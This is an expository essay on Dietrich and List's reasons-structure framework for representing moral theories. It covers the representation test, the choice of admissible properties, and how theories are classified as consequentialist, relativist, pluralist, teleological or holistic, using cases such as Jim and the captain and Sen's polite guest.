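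if, for each y ∈ [K], the set P(x, K) is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of the set P(y, K), then x ∈ R(K).

Under Richter's original condition, the evidence about x came from x's own record in other contexts. Here it comes from the record of any option with the same admissible properties. Another option's record can therefore count as evidence about x, and x's own record does not count in contexts where its properties are different.

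In their 2016 paper on individual choice, Dietrich and List had split this requirement into a pair of axioms. In moral terms, they are:

- **Equal treatment.** If two options on the same menu have the same admissible properties, either both are permissible or neither is.
- **Coherence.** If a set of properties is on offer in a context, and is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of every set on offer there, then some option with that set is permissible there.

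Together, these are equivalent to the single axiom. Coherence also implies that if two contexts offer exactly the same sets of properties, the same sets must be permissible in both, which helps in spotting failures.

Every representable set of verdicts satisfies the axiom. Suppose that a reasons structure ⟨N, ⊵⟩ yields R, and that x meets the "if" part of the axiom in K. Then for each y on the menu, some context K′ has a permissible option x′ with the same admissible properties as x, and an available option y′ with the same admissible properties as y. Those properties include the context properties, so K and K′ have the same context properties. By the constraint on relevance functions, the same properties are then relevant in both contexts. So x′ has the same relevant properties as x, and y′ has the same ones as y. Since x′ is permissible in K′, its relevant properties outweigh or tie with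 those of y′, so the relevant properties of x also outweigh or tie with those of y. This holds for every y on the menu, so x is permissible in K. The argument would fail without the constraint, because a structure could then make different properties relevant in two contexts with the same context properties.

Conversely, suppose the verdicts satisfy the axiom. Let every admissible property be relevant in every context, and let S ⊵ S′ mean that S is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of S′. If x is permissible in K, then by definition x's set outweighs or ties with every set on the menu. If x's set does so, the axiom makes x permissible. This structure therefore reproduces the verdicts exactly. Few people would endorse it, since it treats every admissible property as relevant in every context, but it proves that a representation exists.

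### Failures and repairs

In an invented case, two acts each produce a total welfare of 10, but one breaks a promise, and a theory permits only the other.

If the only admissible properties are amounts of total welfare, both acts have the set {total is 10}. The theory permits one of them, so this set is choice-worthy in the presence of itself. Since no other set is available, the axiom implies that breaking the promise is also permissible. But the theory forbids breaking the promise, so the test fails. No weighing relation can distinguish the two acts by total welfare alone.

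If we add "breaks a promise" to the list, the act that breaks the promise has the set {total is 10, breaks a promise}, and the other act still has {total is 10}. The theory's verdict gives no reason to call the larger set choice-worthy in the presence of the smaller one, so the axiom no longer implies that breaking the promise is permissible. The theory now passes the test, and a reasons structure gives its verdict if {total is 10} ties with itself and strictly outweighs {total is 10, breaks a promise}.

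That failure concerned equal treatment within one context. The official's choice among policies A, B and C illustrates a failure across contexts. On the entitlement theory, only B is permissible when everyone is entitled to 6, and only A when person 1 is entitled to 12 and the others to 4. If amounts of total welfare are again the only admissible properties, both contexts offer the sets {total is 20}, {total is 18} and {total is 15}. The permissible set should then be the same in both, but it is {total is 18} in the first and {total is 20} in the second. Adding the property "this person gets at least their entitlement" for each person fixes this.

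When a test fails, one can give up a verdict instead of adding a property. A utilitarian who noticed the failure in the promise case would probably conclude that the theory was wrong to forbid breaking the promise, and would leave the list of properties unchanged.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that we have added the right property. If breaking the promise happens to involve a train journey, "involves a train journey" separates the two acts just as well. This is Schwarz's problem of the coloured cups again. More verdicts help rule out such properties. If the theory also forbids breaking a promise when neither act involves travel and both produce the same welfare, the list with the train journey fails, but the list with promise-breaking still passes.

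### When every set of verdicts passes

At the other extreme, suppose the list includes every property of the form "the option is x, and the context is K". Dietrich and List call such properties "maximally specific", because only one option in one context has each of them. Any verdicts at all then have a representation. To construct it, make all the maximally specific properties relevant in every context, and define the weighing relation by

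{being x in K} ⊵ {being y in K} if and only if x ∈ R(K) and y ∈ [K].

Each option has exactly one relevant property in each context. If x is permissible in K, its property outweighs or ties with that of every available option. If x is impermissible, its property does not even tie with itself. The formula therefore returns any R we start with, so even a theory that decided the permissibility of each option in each context by coin toss would have a reasons structure.

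The axiom is useless here because no set of properties ever occurs twice. The only evidence about x in K is the verdict on x in K, so the "if" part of the axiom holds only when x is already permissible.

Maximally specific properties look contrived, but a small count suggests that properties that aren't contrived can also make the test uninformative. Three options, a, b and c, give seven contexts, one for each menu they can form. If something must be permissible in every context, there is one possible verdict for each single-option menu, three for each pair and seven for the full menu, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible sets of verdicts.

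| Admissible properties | Sets of verdicts that pass, out of 189 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One property that a has and b and c lack | 3 |
| "Is a", "is b" and "is c" | 25 |
| "Is a", "is b", "is c" and "exactly three options are available" | 189 |

If no properties are admissible, the options are all alike, so all must be permissible in every menu. If each option has its own property, the verdicts on pairs determine the verdict on the full menu of three. There are 27 possible sets of verdicts on the pairs, but two of them form cycles that would leave nothing permissible on the full menu, so 25 remain. Adding the property "exactly three options are available" makes the verdict on the full menu independent of the verdicts on pairs, so every set of verdicts can be represented.

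None of those four properties is bizarre, but there are so few contexts that no combination of sets on offer recurs, so any verdicts pass the test. With a fourth option, several menus would have three members, and the verdicts on them could conflict again. Dietrich and List compare choosing the admissible properties to choosing the variables in a regression, where statisticians should be permissive within reason. The comparison fits here because a regression with as many variables as data points can also fit anything.

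### What to put on the list

Dietrich and List suggest admitting properties that are natural, simple, salient to human beings, or plausible as features that make acts right. They do not define these criteria or say what to do when they conflict, which can easily happen. "Total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative" is neither simple nor especially natural, but it is the property satisficing utilitarians care about. Skin colour is simple and salient but does not make any act right. A racist moral theory may still treat it as relevant, and anyone who wants to represent that theory accurately has to admit that property.

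Plausibility as a right-making feature seems the most relevant criterion, but it has two readings. Decision theorists have met the same ambiguity when asking how finely to describe outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss John Broome's principle that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the outcomes differ in politeness, for example, this could mean that the preference makes sense of the person's choices, given that the person cares about politeness, or that politeness is worth caring about in the situation.

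For moral theories, the lenient reading admits a property if someone could intelligibly hold that it matters, and the strict reading admits it only if it might really matter. The lenient reading suits a format meant for rival theories, because the strict one would settle some moral disagreements before any theory was represented. The lenient reading also seems closer to Dietrich and List's definition, which admits any property that might matter according to some moral theory.

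Being lenient about which properties to admit makes the list longer and the test weaker. If a theory has advocates, the obvious remedy is to admit the properties they cite and few others. If we have only verdicts, it seems best to start with a short list, extend it only if it fails, and check each addition against new cases, as with the train journey.

None of this explains what it is for a property to make an act right. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define an agent's motivating properties as those that are the agent's reasons, but then the model could not also serve as an analysis of what a reason is. Likewise, if we choose the list by asking which properties might make acts right, we must already have some grasp of what that means, which the formalism does not provide.

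### The charge of being ad hoc

A critic can fairly ask whether the approach is ad hoc if it lets us lengthen the list of admissible properties whenever verdicts fail the test. Dietrich and List reply that the list is an auxiliary hypothesis, and that practically every scientific theory depends on such hypotheses, which its defenders can revise when observations go against it. For example, when Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's predictions, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Newton's theory survived for a time, until the contrary evidence became overwhelming and Einstein's theory replaced it.

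Dietrich and List add that classical choice theory also leaves the modeller a choice, namely how to describe the options. A modeller who describes them finely enough can make any pattern of choice fit a ranking, just as one who admits enough properties can make it fit a reasons structure. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), an early version of their work, argues more sharply that the classical theorist, who takes the options as given, makes an unstated assumption about how to tell them apart, whereas a list of properties makes that assumption explicit.

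The comparison is sound, within limits. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the usual consistency conditions become uninteresting once the options are described so finely that no choices can violate them. A moral philosopher who individuates acts as finely as needed to keep a single ranking has no grounds to object that Dietrich and List can always add a property.

But a weakness remains even if two approaches share it. Decision theorists have long worried about the classical version. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that if we may reinterpret consequences without constraint, the theory is empty as both a description of behaviour and a guide to it. They also object that redescription usually saves a principle trivially. The principle then no longer applies to the troublesome choices, so it neither conflicts with them nor explains them. They would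 like the principle, together with one of the two choices in a puzzle, to imply the other.

Dietrich and List's approach can meet this demanding standard for Sen's cake. Suppose that "not the largest piece on offer" is the only admissible property. Both plates then offer the same two sets of properties, the set containing this property and the empty set. On the full plate, only the pieces with the property are permissible. By the test, the same must hold on the reduced plate, where only the small piece has it. The verdict on the full plate therefore implies the verdict on the reduced plate, although the two had looked inconsistent.

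The result no longer holds if we also admit the properties "big", "medium" and "small". The medium piece then has {medium, not the largest} on the full plate and {medium} on the reduced one, so the sets of properties available on the two plates no longer match. The verdicts still pass the test, but only because it no longer connects them. So the reply to the charge of being ad hoc is convincing when a short list of properties links many cases, and it gets weaker with every property added to save a single verdict.

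### How large the "very large class" is

Dietrich and List say their result covers "any moral theory within a very large class". How large the class is depends on which properties we admit. If we admit every logically possible property, the class contains every rightness function, including those settled by tossing coins. It excludes a theory that forbids breaking a promise when nothing else is at stake if we admit only amounts of total welfare. So saying that a theory has a representation is informative only if we also say which properties we admitted.

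A more interesting claim is that the theories philosophers defend pass the test with the properties their defenders cite. This is plausible, and Dietrich and List support it with a good range of examples, from utilitarianism to strict theories of rights. But the theorem doesn't establish it, and someone could still produce a serious theory that passes only with a contrived list of properties.

We can refute a particular representation even when some representation trivially exists. In their work on individual choice, Dietrich and List distinguish the claim that an agent has some reasons structure from the claim that the agent has a particular one. The same distinction applies to moral theories. Suppose someone proposes that only total welfare and broken promises matter in common-sense morality, and that any broken promise outweighs any amount of welfare. We can refute this with one case in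 which common sense permits breaking a minor promise to save a life.

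## Classifying a theory by what matters and how

Philosophers sort moral theories with labels such as "consequentialist", "relativist" and "pluralist", but often disagree about what the labels mean. Once we represent a theory by a relevance function and a weighing relation, we can define such labels as features of these two parts and check whether the theory has them. Dietrich and List define six distinctions this way. Four classify theories by what matters, which the relevance function specifies, and two by how it matters, which the weighing relation specifies.

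The labels apply to reasons structures rather than to verdicts, so two structures that permit exactly the same options can have different labels.

### Consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories

Dietrich and List call a reasons structure consequentialist if only option properties are ever relevant, and non-consequentialist if a relational or context property is relevant in even one context. Utilitarianism is consequentialist because amounts of total welfare are option properties. The entitlement theory, the theory of Sen's polite guest, and satisficing utilitarianism (when represented by the property "good enough") are non-consequentialist because their relevant properties are relational.

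The result for satisficing will surprise many people, since satisficers of this kind care only about welfare. Kagan, in *Is Norcross Right about Right*, lists satisficing with maximizing among the more traditional consequentialist accounts of rightness. But *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* concludes that nobody can defend satisficing well within a consequentialist framework, because the best defence appeals to reasons for action other than maximizing value of any sort.

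The example of the polite guest raises a broader objection. Consequentializers count an act as part of its own outcome, and this wide notion of an outcome is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the guest takes the biggest piece, the outcome then includes the fact that he took the biggest piece on offer, and a consequentialist can rank that outcome low. Sen himself distinguishes a "culmination outcome", which is only the end result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how it came about. If comprehensive outcomes count as consequences, the guest cares only about consequences.

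Game theorists face a similar question. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* explains that classical game theory identifies a game's consequences with the actions the players actually take, but that a player may also care about what someone would have done at a point the game never reached. For instance, a person who walks out of a tense discussion with a friend might care how the friend would have behaved if the discussion had continued.

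Dietrich and List reply that anyone who doubts their definition should describe the options and contexts more carefully. Whatever counts as a consequence of choosing an option belongs in the description of the option, and the context should contain only the situation of the choice, including the alternatives. But then the test gives an answer only after we have decided what counts as a consequence, which is what the two sides disagree about. Schwarz notes that the alternatives people really compare must be specific enough to settle everything they care about, including politeness. Dietrich and List divide each of these specific alternatives into an option and a context, and where they divide them determines how the theory is classified.

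Dietrich and List's better argument is that a wider definition of consequentialism may exclude nothing. Dreier and Portmore already let consequentialists care about properties that depend on who is acting. The polite guest would still not count as a consequentialist, because the guest's concern depends on the menu. If we also admit properties that depend on the menu, and then any others that turn out to be needed, every theory with a representation will count as consequentialist. This is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, though not necessarily at option properties. It may be more informative to call a theory's relevant properties "menu-related", a term they also define, and avoid the word "consequentialist".

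Moving the factor of 0.8 into the weighing relation gives satisficing a consequentialist structure. The verdicts stay the same for positive totals, but total welfare becomes the only property that matters, and it is an option property. Dietrich and List say that any representation of satisficing must involve context-related properties, but by their own definitions this one does not. This representation counts as consequentialist because they do not require a consequentialist's weighing relation to be transitive. Brown, who does require a transitive ranking, excludes satisficing however we represent it.

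### Universalist and relativist theories

A reasons structure is universalist if the same properties are relevant in every context, so that N is constant, and relativist if N varies. Utilitarianism, the entitlement theory and both versions of satisficing are universalist. The theory that officials should maximize welfare in emergencies and satisfy entitlements at other times is relativist. Communitarians who think that what matters depends on a society's practices and shared meanings also hold relativist theories.

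"Relativist" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary debates about morality. Someone who accepts the emergency theory may believe that it is true for everyone, everywhere. The theory is relativist only because different properties matter in different situations.

This distinction is easy to confuse with the previous one because both concern dependence on context. A person may care about different properties in different contexts, or always care about one property that an option has only in some contexts. In their paper on individual choice, Dietrich and List describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they have not, although the reform and its effects would be the same. We can represent the professor as always caring about whether a vote would support a reform that breached procedure. This representation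 is universalist because the concern never changes, and non-consequentialist because the same vote has that property in one context and lacks it in the other.

The polite guest's theory is universalist for the same reason. Schwarz points out that Dietrich and List can explain choices that depend on the menu without varying the set of relevant properties. They need the set to vary for cases like weak-willed William, who stops caring about politeness when he smells chocolate.

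Dietrich and List suggest that, in individual choice, shifts in what a person cares about often reflect limited rationality, such as being swayed by the wording of a question. They also suggest that caring about context-related properties often reflects more sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms. They do not claim that this always holds, and it would be a mistake to apply it to ethics, because a theory on which emergencies change what matters need not involve any lapse of attention.

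### Two places for agent-relativity

Roughly, a theory is agent-neutral if its prescriptions do not depend on who is acting, other things being equal, and agent-relative if they do. To make this precise, Dietrich and List write the context as a triple ⟨i, Y, γ⟩, where i is the agent, Y is the menu and γ covers the other circumstances. The agent can then affect a reasons structure in two ways. The structure is "agent-variant" if the set of relevant properties changes with the agent, and "agent-related" if the relevant properties include some that an option has relative to one agent and lacks relative to another.

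Ethical egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for themselves, can take either form. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose between two distributions of welfare. The first gives Ann 7 and Bob 2, and the second gives Ann 3 and Bob 5. According to egoism, Ann should choose the first and Bob should choose the second.

- In the agent-variant representation, the relevant properties are "Ann's welfare is w" when Ann is choosing and "Bob's welfare is w" when Bob is. These are option properties, so the structure is consequentialist, but it is relativist because N changes with the agent.
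- In the agent-related representation, the relevant properties are always of the form "the agent's welfare is w". The structure is universalist, but it is non-consequentialist, because the first distribution has the property "the agent's welfare is 7" only when Ann is choosing.

In both representations of egoism, more of the agent's welfare outweighs less. The agent-variant one also requires "the agent is Ann" and "the agent is Bob" to be admissible context properties, since contexts with the same context properties must have the same relevant properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts egoism as a consequentialist theory that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent. This classification agrees with the agent-variant representation and conflicts with the agent-related one. The choice between them seems to me a matter of convenience.

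### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams's case of Jim, published in 1973, shows why many philosophers want agent-relative theories. In Dietrich and List's version, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people when Jim passes by. The captain offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills the tenth himself.

Dietrich and List describe each option by how many people die and who kills them. The option is ⟨1, Jim⟩ if Jim accepts and ⟨10, Captain⟩ if he declines. They then compare two theories.

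According to the first theory, only the number of deaths matters, and fewer deaths outweigh more. The option ⟨1, Jim⟩ has the property set {1 death} and ⟨10, Captain⟩ has {10 deaths}, so Jim must accept. The number of deaths is an option property, and the verdict would be the same for anyone who faced the same two options.

The other theory forbids killing and distinguishes sharply between killing people and letting them die. It adds the property "the chooser kills someone", and any set without this property strictly outweighs any set with it. For Jim, the options now have these sets:

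- ⟨1, Jim⟩: {1 death, the chooser kills someone}
- ⟨10, Captain⟩: {10 deaths}

So Jim must decline, although nine more people will die. When the captain is choosing, ⟨10, Captain⟩ has the property "the chooser kills someone", so the theory forbids it. Because the added property is agent-related, the structure is agent-relative and non-consequentialist.

The number of deaths still matters under the prohibition, but only among options in which the chooser kills nobody. If Jim could also distract the captain so that three of the ten escaped, he would have to do that. But he may not kill anyone, however many deaths that would prevent. A set that includes killing does not even tie with itself, so he could face a dilemma. Someone who thinks Jim may kill one person to save a million can keep the same relevant properties and change the weighing, so that {1 death, the chooser kills someone} outweighs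 {1,000,000 deaths}.

As with egoism, we could move the agent-relativity into the relevance function. Each option already specifies who does the killing, so "Jim kills someone" is an option property. We could make that property relevant when Jim is choosing, and "the captain kills someone" relevant when the captain is. The prohibition would then be consequentialist by Dietrich and List's definition, though relativist.

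Williams argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do that they do not have for what they let others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some consequentializers use this idea to defend agent-relative rankings. On their view, Jim should prefer the outcome in which the captain kills to the one in which Jim himself kills an innocent person. Either representation can record a prohibition based on this idea, but neither includes the idea itself, since a reasons structure records that Jim's killing matters but not why.

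### Weights that depend on the agent

Agents can also differ in how much weight they should give to the same considerations. In an example that John Broome suggested to Dietrich and List, Alf is the father of Alfie and Bert of Bertie. Parents should promote the welfare of all children, but give their own child's welfare twice as much weight. If a is Alfie's welfare and b is Bertie's, Alf should maximize 2a + b and Bert a + 2b.

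For instance, suppose that one option gives Alfie 5 and Bertie 4, and another gives Alfie 3 and Bertie 7.

| | Alfie 5, Bertie 4 | Alfie 3, Bertie 7 | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alf (2a + b) | 14 | 13 | Alfie 5, Bertie 4 |
| Bert (a + 2b) | 13 | 17 | Alfie 3, Bertie 7 |

The most direct way to represent this theory is to let the weighing relation vary. Dietrich and List define a generalized reasons structure, which has a separate weighing relation for each context. As with relevance, contexts with the same context properties must have the same weighing relation, so "the agent is Alf" must be an admissible property. The two children's welfare levels are relevant for both fathers, and only the weighing differs. Dietrich and List call such a structure "weighing-relativist".

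The definitions of agent-relativity above do not cover this structure. Its relevant properties do not change with the agent, and none of them is agent-related, yet Alf and Bert have different duties when they face the same options. So if we allow weighing relations to vary, we also need to count a theory as agent-relative when its weighing relation changes with the agent.

An ordinary reasons structure, with one weighing relation, can express the same duties in at least two ways. The first makes the agent's identity relevant. The set {Alfie 5, Bertie 4, the agent is Alf} then outweighs {Alfie 3, Bertie 7, the agent is Alf}, and the order reverses if we replace Alf with Bert in both sets. The second uses the properties "the welfare of the agent's child is c" and "the other child's welfare is d", and ranks sets by 2c + d. This second way seems the most natural of the three representations,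 because it expresses a single principle that applies to both fathers.

Both of these structures are non-consequentialist, but much of their difference from consequentialist structures disappears if we consider only one father's choices. When Alf is always the agent, "the agent is Alf" is true of every option, so we can leave it out. "The welfare of the agent's child" is then always Alfie's welfare, which depends only on the option.

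### Monistic and pluralistic theories

A reasons structure is monistic if every option has exactly one relevant property in each context, and pluralistic if some option has two or more. Dietrich and List set aside options with no relevant properties. Utilitarianism, egoism and satisficing utilitarianism are monistic. The theory that forbids Jim to kill is pluralistic, because an option can have two relevant properties, the number of deaths and the fact that the chooser kills someone. Utilitarianism with added constraints is pluralistic too, as are theories that assess options by several human capabilities, such as being healthy and being able to take part in public life.

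This way of counting oddly classifies the entitlement theory as pluralistic, because policy B in the official's choice satisfies three people's entitlements and so has three relevant properties. But only one kind of thing matters according to the theory. If we replaced the three properties with the single property "three entitlements are satisfied", the theory would be monistic and its verdicts would stay the same.

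Dietrich and List mention that a theory could instead be called monistic if all its relevant properties are of the same kind, such as welfare or rights. That would make the entitlement theory monistic and leave the prohibition on killing pluralistic. This definition also seems closer to what pluralists mean. Elinor Mason, whom Dietrich and List quote, describes pluralists as holding that there are several values which do not reduce to one another or to a "super value". But the definition requires a way to decide when two properties are of the same kind, which the formalism does not provide.

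### Teleological theories and the transitivity of weighing

Philosophers usually call a theory teleological if it permits the best available options according to some theory of goodness, which need not be about consequences alone. Dietrich and List count a reasons structure as teleological if its weighing relation is transitive and reflexive (every set ties with itself). If we accept that betterness is transitive, we can then read S ⊵ S′ as "S is at least as good as S′".

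Most of the examples pass this test. The prohibition on killing fails only because sets that include killing do not tie with themselves. The version of satisficing based on total welfare fails for a more important reason, which is that "at least 0.8 times as much" is not transitive.

Some moral judgements seem to require an intransitive relation. Larry Temkin has used such judgements to argue that betterness itself is intransitive. Dietrich and List consider a case in this spirit, which they take from Alex Voorhoeve. An agent can do one of the following, with total welfare as shown:

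- Terminal: cure one young person of a terminal illness (5,000).
- Considerable: save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment (10,000).
- Slight: save several billion people from a very slight impairment (15,000).

Many people would choose Considerable over Terminal and Slight over Considerable, because more welfare is at stake. But they would choose Terminal over Slight, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare any number of others a tiny impairment. If each option has the same relevant properties in every context, these judgements form a cycle.

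Dietrich and List avoid the cycle by adding a relational property D, "disrespectful". An option is disrespectful if, for some available alternative, choosing the option costs someone very significantly more than choosing the alternative would cost anyone. They assume that, among these three options, only Slight is ever disrespectful, and only when Terminal is available. The relevant properties in every context are total welfare and D, and the weighing relation ranks the sets as follows:

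{15,000} ▷ {10,000} ▷ {5,000} ▷ {15,000, D} ▷ {10,000, D} ▷ {5,000, D}

| Available options | Their sets of relevant properties | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, Considerable | {5,000}, {10,000} | Considerable |
| Considerable, Slight | {10,000}, {15,000} | Slight |
| Terminal, Slight | {5,000}, {15,000, D} | Terminal |
| All three | {5,000}, {10,000}, {15,000, D} | Considerable |

The relation is transitive because Slight has different sets of relevant properties in different contexts. The structure is therefore teleological, though it is non-consequentialist.

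Dietrich and List discuss only the choices between pairs, but their structure also implies the last row, which we can use to test the approach. A cyclic weighing of the three options would give the same verdicts on the pairs, but under the outweigh-all rule it would permit none of them when all three are available. The disrespect structure requires the agent to choose Considerable in that case. It also implies that if curing the young person becomes impossible, the agent should switch from Considerable to Slight. Someone who rejects that switch needs a different account of the three original judgements.

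It is less clear that this answers Temkin. The transitive relation holds between sets of properties, and no transitive ranking of the three options themselves matches the judgements about pairs. Temkin also differs from Dietrich and List on what varies. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* (Dancy 2005) reports that Temkin calls a moral idea "essentially comparative" if the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may vary from pair to pair. Taken literally, this means that relevance itself varies, which would make the theory relativist. In Dietrich and List's structure, disrespect is always relevant, but whether an option has it varies.

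Schwarz thinks that an account of what ultimately matters, and how, belongs to a theory of value, though he notes that Dietrich and List disagree. His reading is natural for a structure that passes the teleological test, because we can treat the weighing relation as a ranking by goodness. It fits the prohibition on killing less well, because an option that is at least as good as every available option, including itself, should not be forbidden.

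### Atomistic and holistic theories

The remaining distinction concerns whether properties contribute to an assessment independently of one another. Dietrich and List call a structure atomistic if its weighing relation is "separable", and holistic otherwise. Separability means that adding the same further properties to two sets never changes how they compare. In symbols, if T has no members in common with S or S′, then

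S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T

The condition applies only where the relation compares S with S′ and also compares the two enlarged sets.

The simplest separable relations are additive. Each property P has a positive or negative weight w(P), and one set outweighs or ties with another if its total weight is at least as great:

S ⊵ S′ if and only if the sum of w(P) over S is at least the sum of w(P) over S′

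The entitlement theory is additive, with a weight of 1 for each satisfied entitlement. The disrespect structure is also additive. If we give the three welfare levels weights of 15, 10 and 5, and disrespect a weight of −11, the six sets have totals of 15, 10, 5, 4, −1 and −6, which is the required order. Any penalty greater than 10 would also work. When a theory has additive weights, we might be able to use them to compare how much is at stake.

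Monistic theories are automatically atomistic, because each option has only one relevant property and there is nothing to combine. The structures in the next table are all atomistic but differ in other ways.

| Structure | Consequentialist | Universalist | Agent-neutral | Monistic | Teleological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entitlement satisfaction | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
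| Satisficing, using "good enough" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Satisficing, using total welfare | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Egoism, using named people's welfare | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Egoism, using "the agent's welfare" | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prohibition on killing | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Disrespect structure | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Jonathan Dancy's "holism of reasons" is the best-known challenge to atomism. Dancy holds that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side. For example, an act's illegality usually counts against it. But if the law wrongly interferes in private life, the act's illegality may be a reason to do it, as a protest.

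To see how this violates separability, let L be "breaks the law" and J be "the law in question is intrusive". Suppose both are relevant in every context. In ordinary cases, obeying the law is better, so ∅ ▷ {L}. When the law is intrusive, breaking it is better, so {L, J} ▷ {J}. But separability would require {J} ▷ {L, J}, because this only adds J to both sides of the ordinary comparison. Additive weights cannot work either, since L would need a negative weight in ordinary cases and a positive weight when the law is intrusive.

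Dancy's claim that a feature may be "no reason at all" in some cases suggests that the set of relevant properties varies. Dietrich and List therefore read Dancy as committed to both holism and relativism, but the two are independent. The law example is holistic but universalist, because L and J are always relevant, and the emergency theory is relativist but atomistic.

Holism is also compatible with consequentialism. Brown follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in denying that the goodness of a whole must equal the sum of the goodness of its parts. Two things might each be better than a third on their own, but worse than it when combined. Brown therefore defines consequentialism in terms of the goodness of whole worlds, which leaves open how their parts contribute.

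The parents' duties show that separability, as Dietrich and List define it, can be a weak requirement. When the agent's identity is one of the relevant properties, {Alfie 5, Bertie 4} outweighs {Alfie 3, Bertie 7} if we add "the agent is Alf" to both sets, but adding "the agent is Bert" instead reverses the order. The structure counts as atomistic even though this reversal looks like holism, because the structure includes no comparison of the two sets without a named agent, so the separability condition does not apply. No additive weights can reproduce the structure, since the agent's identity adds the same amount to both sides and cannot reverse their order. If the relevant properties are instead the welfare of the agent's child, c, and that of the other child, d, additive weights of 2c and d reproduce it.

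## Different representations of the same verdicts

Egoism, satisficing utilitarianism and the parents' duties to Alfie and Bertie each have more than one reasons structure, and these structures give the same verdicts but different reasons for them. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", because a theory's verdicts do not determine the reasons structure behind them.

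Underdetermination limits what anyone can infer from verdicts. For example, if every set of verdicts had a monistic representation, no list of someone's verdicts could prove that they were a pluralist. Dietrich and List therefore ask, for each of six attributes, whether every theory that has a representation also has a representation with that attribute, given the same admissible properties.

| Attribute | Can every representable theory have it? |
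|---|---|
| Universalist | Yes, though context-related properties may become relevant |
| Agent-neutral (relevant properties do not vary with the agent) | Yes, though agent-related properties may become relevant |
| Agent-neutral (no agent-related property is relevant) | No |
| Consequentialist | No |
| Monistic | Only if we may combine properties into new ones |
| Atomistic | Only if we may combine properties into new ones |
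| Teleological | Not always, unless we admit further properties |

### From relativist to universalist

The result for universalism is the most surprising, because relativism looks like a substantive view about morality. Suppose an official should maximize total welfare in an emergency and, at other times, the welfare of whoever is worst off. Policy A has a total of 20 and a lowest level of 4, while policy B has 18 and 6. The official should choose A in an emergency and B otherwise. In the obvious representation, totals are relevant in emergencies and lowest levels at other times. This structure is relativist because the relevant properties change with the context, and consequentialist because they are all option properties.

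To make it universalist, we let totals, lowest levels and "there is an emergency" be relevant in every context. The weighing relation compares two sets by their totals if both include the emergency, and by their lowest levels if neither does:

{total 20, lowest 4, emergency} ▷ {total 18, lowest 6, emergency}

{total 18, lowest 6} ▷ {total 20, lowest 4}

The verdicts are the same as before, and the relevant properties no longer vary.

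Every representable theory has a universalist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. The structure used to prove the representation theorem makes all admissible properties relevant in every context, so it is universalist, and it reproduces any verdicts that pass the test. This works because the constraint on relevance functions lets different properties be relevant in two contexts only if the contexts differ in some admissible context property. We can then make that context property relevant and let the weighing relation depend on it.

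The new structure in this example is no longer consequentialist, because "there is an emergency" is a context property. We cannot leave the emergency out. If only totals and lowest levels were relevant in every context, A and B would have the same sets of relevant properties on both days, so the verdicts would have to be the same too. The new structure is also pluralistic, and it is holistic because adding "emergency" to both sides reverses a comparison. The original was monistic and atomistic.

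The same result covers one sense of agent-neutrality, because if the relevant properties never need to vary, they never need to vary with the agent. Egoists can always use the property "the agent's welfare is w" instead of naming Ann or Bob. But that property is agent-related, so egoism remains agent-relative in the other sense. Under egoism, Ann and Bob have different duties when they face the same two distributions. With a fixed weighing relation, any representation of egoism must therefore make different properties relevant for each of them or include a relevant property that depends on who is acting.

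Dietrich and List can usually also eliminate a weighing relation that varies with the context. They add the context properties that change the weighing to the relevant properties, as when "the agent is Alf" was added to the two children's welfare levels. Their proof covers every theory in which those context properties were not already relevant.

### Politeness without context-related properties

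Dietrich and List hold that some moral verdicts can't be given a consequentialist representation. At Sen's dinner party, whether a choice is polite depends on what else is on the plate, and they hold that no structure in which only option properties are relevant gives the right verdicts.

Dietrich and List qualify this kind of claim by requiring that the admissible properties not be so rich that a contrived, "gerrymandered" relativism can replace context-related properties. The following example, which is not theirs, suggests that a few properties are enough to violate this condition. Suppose the admissible properties include "is the big piece", "is the medium piece" and the context property "the big piece is available". When the big piece is available, let "is the big piece" be the only relevant property. When it is not, let "is the medium piece" be the only one. Let ∅ tie with itself and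 strictly outweigh both {is the big piece} and {is the medium piece}.

On the full plate, the medium and small pieces both have the set ∅, so both are permissible. On the reduced plate, only the small piece has ∅, so the guest must take it. These verdicts match Sen's. Every relevant property is an option property, and by Dietrich and List's definitions the structure is consequentialist and relativist.

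It is a poor account of politeness because it requires a new rule for each new plate and does not explain what the rules have in common. But none of its properties is strange, so a list restricted to natural or salient properties would not obviously exclude it.

### Combining properties

Dietrich and List can turn any pluralistic structure into a monistic one if they may introduce new properties. For each set of relevant properties that an option can have, they define one new property, which an option has if it has exactly those relevant properties and no others. The new weighing relation compares these properties just as the old one compared the sets. Under the prohibition on killing, Jim's options then have one relevant property each:

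- ⟨1, Jim⟩: {there is 1 death and the chooser kills someone}
- ⟨10, Captain⟩: {there are 10 deaths and the chooser kills nobody}

The set for ⟨10, Captain⟩ still outweighs the set for ⟨1, Jim⟩, so Jim must still decline. Like every monistic structure, the new one is atomistic, and it is relativist only if the original was. But someone who accepts the prohibition thinks that deaths and killing are separate considerations, and the new structure does not show this. Dietrich and List concede that such representations will often be unilluminating.

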